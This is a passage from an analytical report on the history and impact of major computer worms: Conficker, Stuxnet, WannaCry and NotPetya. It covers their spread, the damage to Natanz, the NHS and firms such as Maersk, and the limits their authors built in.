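The sinkhole records support this for Conficker A and B, since they show millions of machines contacting the defenders' servers. But Conficker A began contacting its daily domains on 26 November 2008, and large-scale blocking started only at the end of January. A few researchers registered domains by hand before then, but the worm's authors needed only one of each day's 250. For about two months they could probably have given orders to a million machines or more, and there is no sign that they attacked anyone. Blocking also can't explain why they did so little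 with Conficker C, which they could still reach in April. Some members of the group admitted that a determined author would eventually have found a mistake to exploit.

Halstead and Righetti say Conficker's creators didn't launch a significant attack because they feared prosecution. Citing a 2019 New York Times article by Mark Bowden, they say the worm spread further than the Ukrainian criminals behind it had intended and became "too hot to use". Consistent with this account, Conficker A checked for a Ukrainian keyboard before it ran, and some analysts thought its author wanted to avoid breaking local law. But Conficker's creators kept releasing new versions after Microsoft offered its reward, and they took part in a fraud just after press coverage had peaked. They were evidently willing to commit crimes, although they may still have avoided an attack serious enough to make governments pursue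 them harder. The 2011 arrests came too late to explain their restraint in 2009.

The attention could also have discouraged Conficker's authors even if they didn't fear arrest. Criminals would presumably pay less to rent a botnet that hundreds of experts were watching. The evidence for this is mostly timing, since the authors released no new version after April 2009. But the press lost interest soon after 1 April, and the authors could have waited for the experts to move on too. The authors still hadn't tried again when the Rendon Group wrote its report in 2010.

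Or Conficker's authors may have just wanted money. Halstead and Righetti classify its motive as financial, which fits both the spam and the fake antivirus. Someone who makes a living from online fraud has little to gain from breaking the Internet. This would explain why they never launched a destructive attack, even if they were never afraid of the police. But it doesn't explain why the fraud ended after less than four weeks, when hundreds of thousands of machines still had Conficker C.

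These explanations are compatible, and each seems to cover a different part of what happened. The blocked domains explain why most of the machines stayed idle after February 2009. The financial motive probably best explains why there was no destructive attack. Fear of prosecution could explain why Conficker's creators gave up on the machines they could still reach, but this explanation has the least direct evidence.

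### Six years of slow clean-up

Blocking the domains did not remove the worm from infected computers. Members of the working group called their efforts to clean them an "absolute failure" and a "complete failure", and at least five million computers were still infected when the Rendon Group interviewed the members.

Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to track the worm's decline in 62 countries. For each country they fitted a logistic curve, like the one for Code Red, up to the peak, followed by a steady percentage decline. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010. In the median country they then fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. The yearly decline was about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, infections halve in about a year and a half, so roughly a sixth of the machines infected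 at the end of 2010 would still have had the worm in September 2014, when nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected.

Asghari and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether national anti-botnet programmes had sped up the decline. Countries including Australia, Germany and Japan had set up programmes that told Internet providers which of their customers had infected machines and helped those customers remove the malware. The researchers compared the rate of decline in these countries with the rate elsewhere and found no clear difference (p = 0.54). If the programmes had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time.

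The test could easily have missed a modest effect, since only a handful of countries had such programmes. The organisers of the German programme also said that much of the country's work against Conficker came before their centre opened in 2010. Still, a large effect would probably have shown up. Providers may have seen little reason to spend money on a botnet that nobody controlled any more. Two North American providers that warned their customers told the researchers that some ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

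Software piracy and a country's general level of computer development mattered much more. Together they explained 78% of the variation between countries in peak infections per user of the vulnerable Windows versions. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy rates had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low ones. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they worry that one will disable the software, so they don't get the patch or Microsoft's removal tool.

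In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it could infect. Owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other people to replace or upgrade their computers.

These machines were also exposed to other criminals. In late 2014 Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's sinkhole records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. Only a small percentage of broadband customers had either infection, yet over six weeks 15% of the addresses with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker records. Some of this overlap could come from different machines using the same address, but a day-by-day comparison still showed an overlap of 6%.

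## How a worm is confined to one target: Stuxnet

Stuxnet used the same Windows flaw as Conficker, along with several others, and infected about 100,000 computers. On almost all of them it did little except copy itself and report back, because its authors had written the payload for one kind of industrial plant. The target was almost certainly the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran.

Aanonsen (2025) writes in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that the United States and Israel developed most of Stuxnet in an operation called Olympic Games. The operation was secret, so this account relies heavily on journalists and their official sources. Researchers could examine the code directly, so the evidence about how the worm worked is much better than the evidence about what it achieved.

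### Reaching computers that are not online

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a metal tube, called a rotor, that turns very fast. At Natanz, small industrial computers called controllers set the speed of the rotors and operated the valves around them. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers that run Siemens software called Step 7. Many such computers never connect to the Internet, so a worm that spreads by scanning Internet addresses, as Code Red did, would not reach them.

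McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected Step 7 project files, so someone had to bring such a file to the right computer. The 2009 version could spread by itself. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) suggests that the worm's developers had lost direct access to the people who could carry it into the plant.

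*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere and two colleagues at the security company Symantec, lists the ways the worm spread. From March 2010 it could infect a computer as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected USB stick. Inside a local network, it spread through the Windows flaw that Conficker had used and another in the Windows printing service, and it copied itself to shared folders and Siemens database servers. It exploited four zero-days, including the printing flaw, which a security magazine had published in April 2009 but Microsoft didn't patch until September 2010.

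Stuxnet's developers couldn't send orders to a computer that was offline, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. They also designed copies on the same network to pass newer versions to each other.

### The limits its authors built in

The most important limit was a check of the equipment. On a computer with Step 7, the worm replaced the file the software uses to communicate with controllers, which let it change a controller's code and hide the change from the engineer.

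Stuxnet attacked motors only when it found a specific combination of equipment, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The controller had to have a certain Siemens processor and a certain communication module. It also had to control enough frequency converters (the power supplies that set a motor's speed) from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian.

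The worm also limited its own copying. It deleted itself from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers, and by default an infected computer stopped infecting new sticks after 21 days. The worm would not infect any computer after 24 June 2012, and it stopped using the printing flaw a year earlier. Symantec also found that it did not infect a computer if a particular Windows setting had a particular value, which may have been a way to mark machines it should avoid.

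These rules slowed the worm but did little to limit how many computers it could infect. Suppose each infected computer infects one USB stick and each stick infects three more computers. After ten rounds, one infection would have become 88,573. Even if every round took the full three weeks, ten rounds would take about seven months, and the worm's end date was three years after the first infections that Symantec could trace. The limit of three also didn't apply to copies sent over a local network.

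### How it got out

From 20 July 2010 Symantec monitored traffic to the two servers that infected machines contacted. By 29 September it had seen about 100,000 infected computers, at addresses in more than 155 countries. Roughly 60% of the computers were in Iran. Each machine sent its name as well as its address, which should have reduced the double counting that affected the figures for Code Red and Conficker. The true number in Iran was probably higher, because Symantec could not see offline machines and Iran seems to have blocked connections to the servers from about 22 August.

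Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the machines it had passed through. Symantec used these records from 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The infected computers belonged to 1,800 network domains, so the worm had spread well beyond those five organisations.

How far Stuxnet spread depended heavily on where it started. The March 2010 version caused 69% of the traced infections, although the April version was almost identical and the attackers had introduced it in more places. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started in a department with weaker security, or that the small sample may be misleading.

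Langner thinks contractors spread Stuxnet beyond Natanz. An engineer who worked there might take an infected laptop to a cement plant, where the worm would infect the laptops of other contractors, who would take it to their own clients. Remote connections between companies could then carry it abroad. A popular explanation is that a programming error let the worm jump from a controller at Natanz to an engineer's laptop, and from there to the Internet. Langner says this can't be true, because an infected controller held only the payload and none of the code for infecting Windows computers.

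Contractors probably also carried the worm into Natanz. The attackers planned for Stuxnet to spread through outside companies, which made it hard to keep inside the plant. Symantec and Langner think the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target. Langner adds that reports from infected machines could have helped them find nuclear sites they didn't know about.

The attackers still lost the operation because the worm spread. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010. By late August, Microsoft had patched the flaw that let it spread from USB sticks, and Iran had cut off the attackers' servers. According to Langner, the attackers couldn't have called off the attack, because they had no way to remove their code from an infected controller. The worm's end date stopped new infections, but that gave them much less control than the ability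 to call off the attack would have.

Stuxnet's creators had a narrow aim and good reasons to avoid attention, so they had more incentive than most to restrain their worm. Despite their limits on copying, it spread outside the plant and outside Iran, but the equipment check appears to have confined the physical damage. NotPetya, a later state attack, also spread beyond its target and wiped machines elsewhere.

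### What it did to the centrifuges

The plant's IR-1 centrifuges broke often even without sabotage. Iran connected them in groups of 164, called cascades, and fitted valves that could isolate a failing centrifuge or release excess gas. The 2007 version of Stuxnet attacked these valves. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators in a loop. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but couldn't leave, and the rising pressure stressed the rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says this attack affected six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, possibly to avoid breaking so many centrifuges that the operators became suspicious.

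The 2009 version changed the rotors' speed instead. For 15 minutes it raised their target speed from about 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600. About 27 days later, in a sequence that took 50 minutes, it set the target almost to zero and then back to normal. It then repeated the cycle.

An IR-1 rotor would probably fly apart at 84,600 revolutions a minute, or 1,410 a second, but Albright and colleagues calculated that the rotors may never have reached that speed. The worm set the Finnish converters to add 0.3525 revolutions per second every second, or about 317 revolutions per second over 15 minutes. Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 revolutions a second, so they would have reached about 1,324. The rotors might still have broken, because they vibrate dangerously at certain speeds while speeding up or slowing down.

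Langner thinks Stuxnet's developers deliberately avoided destroying all of Iran's centrifuges at once. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in storage, so it could have replaced them all. A steady series of unexplained failures would waste more of the engineers' time and make them doubt their own work. His explanation is plausible, but he inferred it from the code. The developers may also have been unsure how much damage each attack would do.

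### A thousand centrifuges and a disputed delay

The best evidence of damage comes from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly. In one section of the plant, 12 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the section's 18 cascades. Albright and colleagues estimated from these reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak of 8,692.

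The timing fits Stuxnet, since the first infection Symantec traced was on 23 June 2009. One attack routine also returned the motors to 1,064 revolutions a second, which an official who followed Iran's programme had given as the IR-1's intended speed. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad said hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

A batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain the losses, although Albright and colleagues thought it odd that faulty machines would have run for so long before failing. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that Natanz used the converters that the worm looked for. Langner points out that outsiders don't know how many controllers the worm infected.

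Even if Stuxnet broke all 1,000 centrifuges, Iran was used to losses on this scale. About 10% of IR-1 centrifuges failed each year, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, or about 870 a year at the plant's peak size. The worm would have added roughly a year's normal breakage within a few months.

Production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher afterwards. It might have risen further without the worm, so this doesn't show that Stuxnet had no effect. According to the newspaper Dawn, Albright and colleagues concluded in February 2011 that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. In a later review, Albright and Andrea Stricker wrote that Iran had largely recovered.

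Langner estimates a two-year delay but doesn't explain how he arrived at it. A delay that long is hard to reconcile with the production figures if it refers to the stockpile, but easier to believe if it refers to the number of centrifuges Iran could install and run reliably.

Two scholars have used Stuxnet to argue that cyberattacks are less powerful than many feared. Jon Lindsay concluded that they are hard to turn into weapons and only slightly increase the power of strong states over weaker ones. Rebecca Slayton (2017) compared the operation's costs and benefits in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* In her summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, she wrote that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was "relatively ineffective".

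Slayton also argues that a fair comparison has to include how much each side valued the result. Aanonsen writes that Israel was pressing for an air strike on Natanz and that the Bush administration wanted an alternative. If Stuxnet helped to prevent a strike, it may have been worth its cost to Washington even if it delayed enrichment only briefly.

### Why the code was not enough

Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers worked for about six months, with other people testing and managing. For the core developers, that is at most five person-years of work. Langner says the operation still needed a state's resources to gather intelligence, get into the plant and, most of all, test the attack.

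Much of the extra effort went into learning about one plant. Stuxnet's developers had to know which controllers Natanz used, what was connected to them, how the cascades were arranged and how fast the rotors turned. Even the IAEA didn't know which frequency converters were there. This kind of information also goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, and Langner says this would have made the valve attack useless.

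Stuxnet's developers also had to test the attack on equipment similar to the target's. Symantec thinks they needed copies of the controllers and the devices attached to them. Langner says they must also have had a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. A mistake could have made the attack do nothing, or crashed a controller and alerted the operators. By contrast, someone writing a worm that encrypts files can test it on a few ordinary computers.

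Slayton concludes that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical equipment, but Langner expects other physical attacks to need fewer resources than Stuxnet did. Power stations and chemical plants often use standard controllers from a handful of manufacturers, so one method might work at many sites. Stuxnet also took over the controllers through their normal features, which a manufacturer can't patch as quickly as a bug. An attacker who didn't mind failing at some sites, or being noticed, could do much less testing. Even so, two plants with identical controllers may run very different machinery, and the attacker would still have to find out what the machinery at each plant is before breaking it.

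## How encrypted files stopped hospitals, and what halted WannaCry

Encrypting an organisation's files takes much less knowledge of the victim than breaking its centrifuges. Almost every large organisation uses Windows and can't work for long without its files, so WannaCry could use the same payload everywhere. It appeared on Friday 12 May 2017 and infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. It reached more than 150 countries, according to the BBC's *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack*. The best-documented victim was the National Health Service (NHS) in England, although it was not a specific target.

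### An exploit from the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry used to get into computers. It attacked the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools, after which anyone could use it against unpatched computers.

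Halstead and Righetti call EternalBlue an elite exploit because it needed no action by the user, gave the attacker extensive control and worked on very widely used software. They think such exploits are much harder to write than the rest of a worm. They attribute WannaCry to North Korea and take the worm's use of EternalBlue as some evidence that the country couldn't develop an elite exploit itself.

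WannaCry existed before the NSA exploit leaked. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), an analysis by a security company, describes it as ordinary ransomware to which someone later added the exploit. A version from February 2017 shared unusual code with malware from Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers have connected to North Korea. The code made the malware's messages look like normal encrypted traffic. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry's creators either had some of Lazarus's code or had copied the technique, so the similarity alone didn't prove that Lazarus was responsible. The US government blamed North Korea in December 2017 and charged Park Jin Hyok in September 2018, according to Adaptive Security, a security company.

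Halstead and Righetti put the worm's doubling time at about 1.2 hours, which is hard to reconcile with the number of infections. At that rate, infections would double fewer than six times in seven hours, so WannaCry would have needed to start on about 4,000 machines to reach 230,000. It may have spread faster at first, or one of the figures may be wrong.

WannaCry failed as extortion. The attackers could not tell which victims had paid, and very few did. Adaptive Security puts the total ransom at about $143,000, or roughly 60 cents per infected machine, while the worldwide loss was probably at least $1 billion.

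### From locked files to cancelled care

In England, WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, including 25 that ran acute hospitals. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, although some had a few infected devices. WannaCry also infected 603 other organisations, nearly all of them GP practices.

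At an infected hospital, staff often couldn't open or update patient records, send test results to GPs, or transfer and discharge patients. Even if a scanner still worked, doctors might be unable to see its scans. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total. That figure understates the problem, because staff disconnected other equipment to protect it, which also disrupted scans and tests on blood and tissue.

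Trusts without infections also lost systems. Some lost access to records they shared with an infected trust when it shut its computers down. Others had received no central advice in time, so they turned off their email or disconnected from the network that links NHS sites. National bodies then couldn't email them instructions. Staff recorded information on paper and shared news over WhatsApp, and someone later had to type the paper records into the computers.

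Precautions could disrupt even a well-prepared hospital. In *Protecting our digital medicine infrastructure*, Adams, Connor and Whittaker (2019) describe the attack's effect on their hospital in north-west England, which had installed Microsoft's patch on more than 1,500 desktop computers in the preceding weeks. When four people reported a strange message at about 11:30 that Friday, the hospital shut down all its systems within 45 minutes. Only 0.6% of its hardware was infected, but it still declared a major incident.

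Five of the infected acute trusts diverted emergency ambulances to other hospitals, and two more needed outside help to keep treating emergency patients. Nobody recorded how many ambulances or patients went elsewhere. By the following Tuesday, only two hospitals were still diverting patients. NHS England, which led the response, ended the emergency on 19 May.

Patients with planned appointments had the most disruption. NHS England counted 6,912 cancellations, excluding follow-up appointments, and used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for possible cancer. The National Audit Office found no count of cancelled GP appointments. The timing of the attack helped because most GP practices close at the weekend, and 44% of practices had installed the necessary patches by Sunday evening.

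### Why some hospitals and not others

Every infected NHS organisation had Windows computers that lacked the patch. On 17 March and 28 April, NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts to install it, but nobody checked whether they had. Trusts could also have kept the worm out by configuring their firewalls properly.

Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which a patch existed. Worldwide, the security company Kaspersky Lab found that 98% of affected computers ran Windows 7 and less than 0.1% ran Windows XP, according to *WannaCry ransomware attack*. People often blame XP, an old system that Microsoft no longer routinely patched. About 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment still used it, and hospitals couldn't always replace it because it was built into equipment such as MRI scanners. But when Kryptos Logic tried to infect an XP machine using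 only the worm's exploits, the payload failed to load or the machine crashed.

Infected trusts also tended to be large, with 23 of the 34 employing more people than the median trust. Some told the National Audit Office that they struggled to combine computer systems after mergers. A large Windows network also gave the worm more machines to reach. Timing probably mattered as well. Twenty-nine of the infected trusts were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England, and NHS England thinks the worm reached these regions earlier in the day, before the kill switch took effect.

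### £92 million or £5.9 million

The two best-known estimates of the cost to the NHS differ by a factor of more than 15, mainly because they count different things. The Department of Health's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) gives the higher estimate, which includes the cost of repairing computer systems. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) gives the lower one, which covers only the value of care that infected trusts did not provide.

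| | Department of Health | Ghafur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lost care | £19 million | £5.9 million |
| IT support and recovery | £73 million | not counted |
| Services covered | all NHS care, including GPs | hospital care at infected trusts |
| Basis for lost care | assumes 1% of a week's care was disrupted | hospital records |
| Total | £92 million | £5.9 million |

Ghafur and colleagues used records of hospital visits from April to June 2017 to compare infected trusts with the others during the week of the attack, and checked that no similar difference appeared in the weeks around it. Infected trusts had about 6% fewer admissions per day, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. Their emergency departments saw 6% fewer patients. They also cancelled about 50% more outpatient appointments than other trusts, which came to about 13,500 extra cancellations over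 the week. Using standard NHS rates, the researchers estimated the value of the lost activity at £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million).

Total activity across all trusts did not change significantly. The outbreak added to an already very large number of cancelled outpatient appointments in English hospitals, which rose from 164,408 in the week before WannaCry to 175,552 in the week of the attack.

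The comparison group may have biased the result. It seems to have included trusts that had shut down systems as a precaution, which would make the estimated loss too low. It also included hospitals that took in diverted patients, which would raise the estimate. If a hospital performed a cancelled operation a month later, the patient suffered a delay, but the NHS did not lose the full value of the operation.

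The Department of Health had much less data to work from, because nobody had systematically collected the costs and it decided that asking every organisation would be too expensive. It put disrupted care at £19 million by assuming that 1% of a week's care was affected. It put IT support during the attack at £0.5 million by assuming that each of the 80 affected trusts needed an extra specialist for five days. The remaining £72 million, nearly four-fifths of the total, is for recovery afterwards. The department based that figure on the size of each organisation and the severity of its disruption, with only a few anecdotal reports as evidence.

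Still, £5.9 million is clearly too low to be the whole cost. Barts Health put its cost at about £4.8 million, including lost income and the experts it hired. If all £72 million fell on the 80 affected trusts, the average would be £900,000 each. That isn't unreasonable next to Barts's figure, but Barts was one of the largest trusts in England and had to divert emergency patients. The true cost was probably in the tens of millions of pounds, and the available data can't narrow it much further.

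### Whether anyone died

Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths, but they could count only deaths in emergency departments. England had 310 such deaths during the week of the attack, compared with 360 the week before and 303 the week after. The difference between infected and uninfected trusts was zero deaths per trust per day, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.1.

This rules out a disaster in emergency departments but not a smaller number of deaths. The average was 0.3 deaths per trust per day, so an extra 0.1 would be an increase of a third, or about 17 more deaths across 25 acute trusts over seven days. The study also couldn't detect deaths on wards, or deaths months later from cancers diagnosed late. If a diverted patient died at another hospital, the death would count against the wrong trust.

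NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. But they relied on their usual reporting channels, and a doctor may not realise that a missing test result or a longer ambulance journey harmed a patient. Ghafur and colleagues themselves call mortality a crude measure of harm.

### A domain that stopped the worm

WannaCry's kill switch depended on a website with a long, meaningless name. Each new copy tried to contact the site first, and if it got an answer, it quit without encrypting files or attacking other computers. At first nobody had registered the name, so the copies got no answer.

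Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, registered the domain that afternoon. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, which he published under his pen name, MalwareTech (2017), describes how it happened. He was on holiday, came back from lunch at about 2:30 and found reports of infections across the NHS. He got a copy of the worm, ran it on a test machine and saw it look up a domain that nobody owned. Over the previous year he had registered several thousand such domains to track infected machines, as researchers had done with Conficker.

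For a while, nobody understood what Hutchins had done. Another researcher asked him for his copy of the worm and couldn't get it to run. Shortly before 6:30, a colleague examined the code and told Hutchins that registering the domain had made the worm encrypt everyone's files. A researcher at the security company Proofpoint had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then blocked his test machine from reaching the domain, ran the worm once more, and it encrypted his files.

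The first lookups of the kill-switch domain came at about nine in the morning, British time. If the worm spread freely for seven hours, the domain began responding at around four in the afternoon, when NHS England declared a major incident. The National Audit Office says a researcher activated the kill switch in the evening, but that seems to be when people found out about it.

Kryptos Logic objected to the popular story that Hutchins stopped WannaCry by accident, since finding and registering such domains was his job. He did register the domain on purpose, but he did not expect it to stop the worm.

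### Why the worm had a kill switch

WannaCry's creators may have deliberately left the domain unregistered so that they could stop the worm by buying it if the worm got out of control. But anyone else could buy it too. Conficker's creators had used encryption to keep outsiders from controlling their worm, and WannaCry's creators could have protected their stop signal in the same way.

Hutchins thought the domain check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for sites that don't exist. Malware can therefore test for a sandbox by contacting a nonexistent site and quitting if it gets a reply. Necurs, an earlier piece of malware, looked up five random domain names and quit if they all led to the same address. WannaCry used a single fixed name, so once Hutchins registered it,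 every copy that could reach the domain quit as it would have in a sandbox.

According to Halstead and Righetti, Hutchins has since claimed that signs in the code suggest the worm escaped slightly earlier than its authors intended. If so, the check could instead be left over from testing. An unfinished worm would also fit the broken payment system, although criminals release faulty software on purpose too.

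The sandbox explanation seems the most convincing because other malware had used a similar trick. But no one can tell from the code alone what its writers wanted, and Halstead and Righetti consider the question open. All three explanations involve a mistake, either choosing a stop signal that a stranger could send or releasing the worm too soon.

### Sixteen million infections that were not machines

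Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". The company based this on requests to the kill-switch domain, which it had pointed at its own server. After removing traffic that looked irrelevant, it counted about 727,000 IP addresses that probably belonged to victims. Many of these sent hundreds to tens of thousands of requests a day, which suggested that many machines shared each address.

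A request shows only that the worm started on some machine. One computer could cause many requests:

- A machine infected before the domain went live kept the worm installed, so it contacted the domain again each time it restarted. Kryptos Logic assumed one to three restarts a day.
- On a machine infected later, the worm quit without installing itself. The machine still lacked the patch, so an infected neighbour could attack it again and cause another request.

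The company estimated that the number of machines was much lower. It thought WannaCry had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand systems before the kill switch worked, then reached another two to three million without harming them. That implies roughly five to eight infections or reinfections per machine. Soon after the outbreak began, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre put the number of potential infections prevented at just over 100,000, according to eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*. That figure is lower partly because the worm had had less time to make requests.

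The kill switch may have saved fewer or more than two to three million machines. Without it, some of their owners would have seen ransom messages nearby and disconnected or patched their machines in time. But the worm would also have kept spreading from every machine it encrypted, and might have reached many that it never touched. Kryptos Logic, which employed Hutchins and stood to benefit from a high estimate, thought tens of millions of infections were plausible.

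Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found 21 more NHS trusts whose computers had contacted the kill-switch domain but whose staff had not been locked out. If all 21 were infected, the kill switch kept the number of locked-out trusts at 34 instead of 55, but some may have contacted the domain only as part of their own security work.

### Keeping the domain online

The kill switch worked only while infected machines could reach the domain. Over the following days, attackers repeatedly flooded the domain's server with traffic, once using the Mirai botnet. If the server had gone down, WannaCry could have started encrypting files again. Some firewall operators and Internet providers may also have blocked the domain because it was associated with malware, which would have left their users at greater risk.

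Other people soon released altered versions of the worm, but these hardly spread. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported on 15 May that its team had registered the domain used by one of them, which was receiving about one connection a second. Kryptos Logic thought someone with basic skills had edited the original program to use a new domain. Removing the domain check would have been just as easy, so the company suspected that whoever did this wanted researchers to find the new kill switches.

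The original worm stayed on many machines, much as Conficker had. More than two years later, Mackenzie wrote in *WannaCry Aftershock* that WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers. In 2018 the same code caused an outbreak at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. The kill switch is less likely to work on an isolated factory network, because machines without Internet access can't reach the domain.

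In May 2019, more than a million computers visible from the Internet still had the old version of Windows file sharing switched on, according to *Ransomware*, a study of attacks on Windows networks. Not all of them were vulnerable, because Microsoft's patch fixed the flaw without turning the feature off. About 2,300 NHS computers were still running Windows XP.

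## How an attack on Ukraine became a worldwide loss: NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, six and a half weeks after WannaCry, and used the same NSA exploit. Its creators targeted Ukraine, much as Stuxnet's had targeted a single plant. About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but most of the measured loss fell on large companies elsewhere and on their customers.

### In through a tax program

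The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to report their taxes. They had planted a backdoor in the program, a hidden way into its users' computers, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of the losses. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used M.E.Doc too.

Inside a network, the worm spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue against computers that lacked Microsoft's patch, which by then was 15 weeks old. It also used Mimikatz, a tool already common among hackers, to find administrators' passwords in an infected computer's memory. With those passwords it could get into computers that had the patch. One unpatched machine could therefore let NotPetya into a whole network, including computers that the patch would have protected from WannaCry.

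NotPetya is named after Petya, ransomware from 2016 that encrypted the index a computer uses to find files on its disk. NotPetya looked like a new version and demanded payment in the same way. But its creators hadn't designed it to keep track of the decryption keys, so they could not have restored anyone's files.

In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), four of them wrote parts of the worm. The indictment also accuses the group of attacking Ukraine's power grid, finance ministry and treasury in 2015 and 2016, which would make NotPetya part of a longer campaign. The indictment sets out the US government's case but doesn't prove it.

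Nobody measured the damage in Ukraine carefully. Dmytro Shymkiv, a senior official who had once run Microsoft's Ukrainian office, said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that about half of those were beyond repair. His 10% figure is consistent with the usual estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine only if the country had about five million computers for more than 40 million people, which seems low.

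### Ten days at Maersk

The Danish company Maersk, which ran the world's largest container shipping line at the time, was one of the worst-hit firms outside Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti, citing a 2018 Wired article by the journalist Andy Greenberg, say the worm reached Maersk's networks because one computer in its Ukrainian operation had M.E.Doc installed.

Maersk contained the malware the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *'NotPetya' cyberattack cost world's largest shipping operator Maersk $300m*, but it still had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which took ten days. At its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gate system stopped working, and staff switched to paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reported that workers used Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes to get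 goods moving from ship to shore.

Crosignani and colleagues report that Maersk's volume fell by only 20% and that its staff handled the other 80% manually. The company's chief executive says in CBNME's *A.P. Moller* (2017) that the attack mainly affected the container line, the port terminals and Damco, another Maersk business, and that volumes suffered for a couple of weeks in July.

Maersk expected the attack to cost it $200 million to $300 million. That is about $4,000 to $6,000 for each of the 49,000 servers and PCs, several times the price of an office computer, so a large part of the cost was probably lost business.

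### What other companies reported

Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses that eight listed companies reported:

| Company | Reported cost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | manufacturing, research and sales stopped for a time, and some orders went unfilled, including vaccines |
| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | its European business, TNT Express, was still doing some work by hand six weeks later |
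| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | see above; this is the top of the company's own range |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | the attack disrupted its worldwide logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | production, shipping and invoicing stopped at a number of sites |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | hospitals lost its dictation and transcription service |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | some sites had no email for days |
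| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | damage was limited because its systems were not fully integrated |

Lost sales often cost more than repairs. Nuance put its lost revenue at $68 million and its restoration costs at $24 million. Mondelez spent $84 million on investigating the attack and restoring its networks, a little under half of its total. But recovery made up nearly four-fifths of the Department of Health's cost estimate for WannaCry, partly because an NHS hospital doesn't lose customers to a competitor when its computers fail.

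The US indictment gives a figure of nearly $1 billion for the combined losses of three victims: the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, and a large American drug manufacturer, presumably Merck. The losses reported by FedEx and Merck alone add up to $1.07 billion, so the prosecutors must have counted some costs differently.

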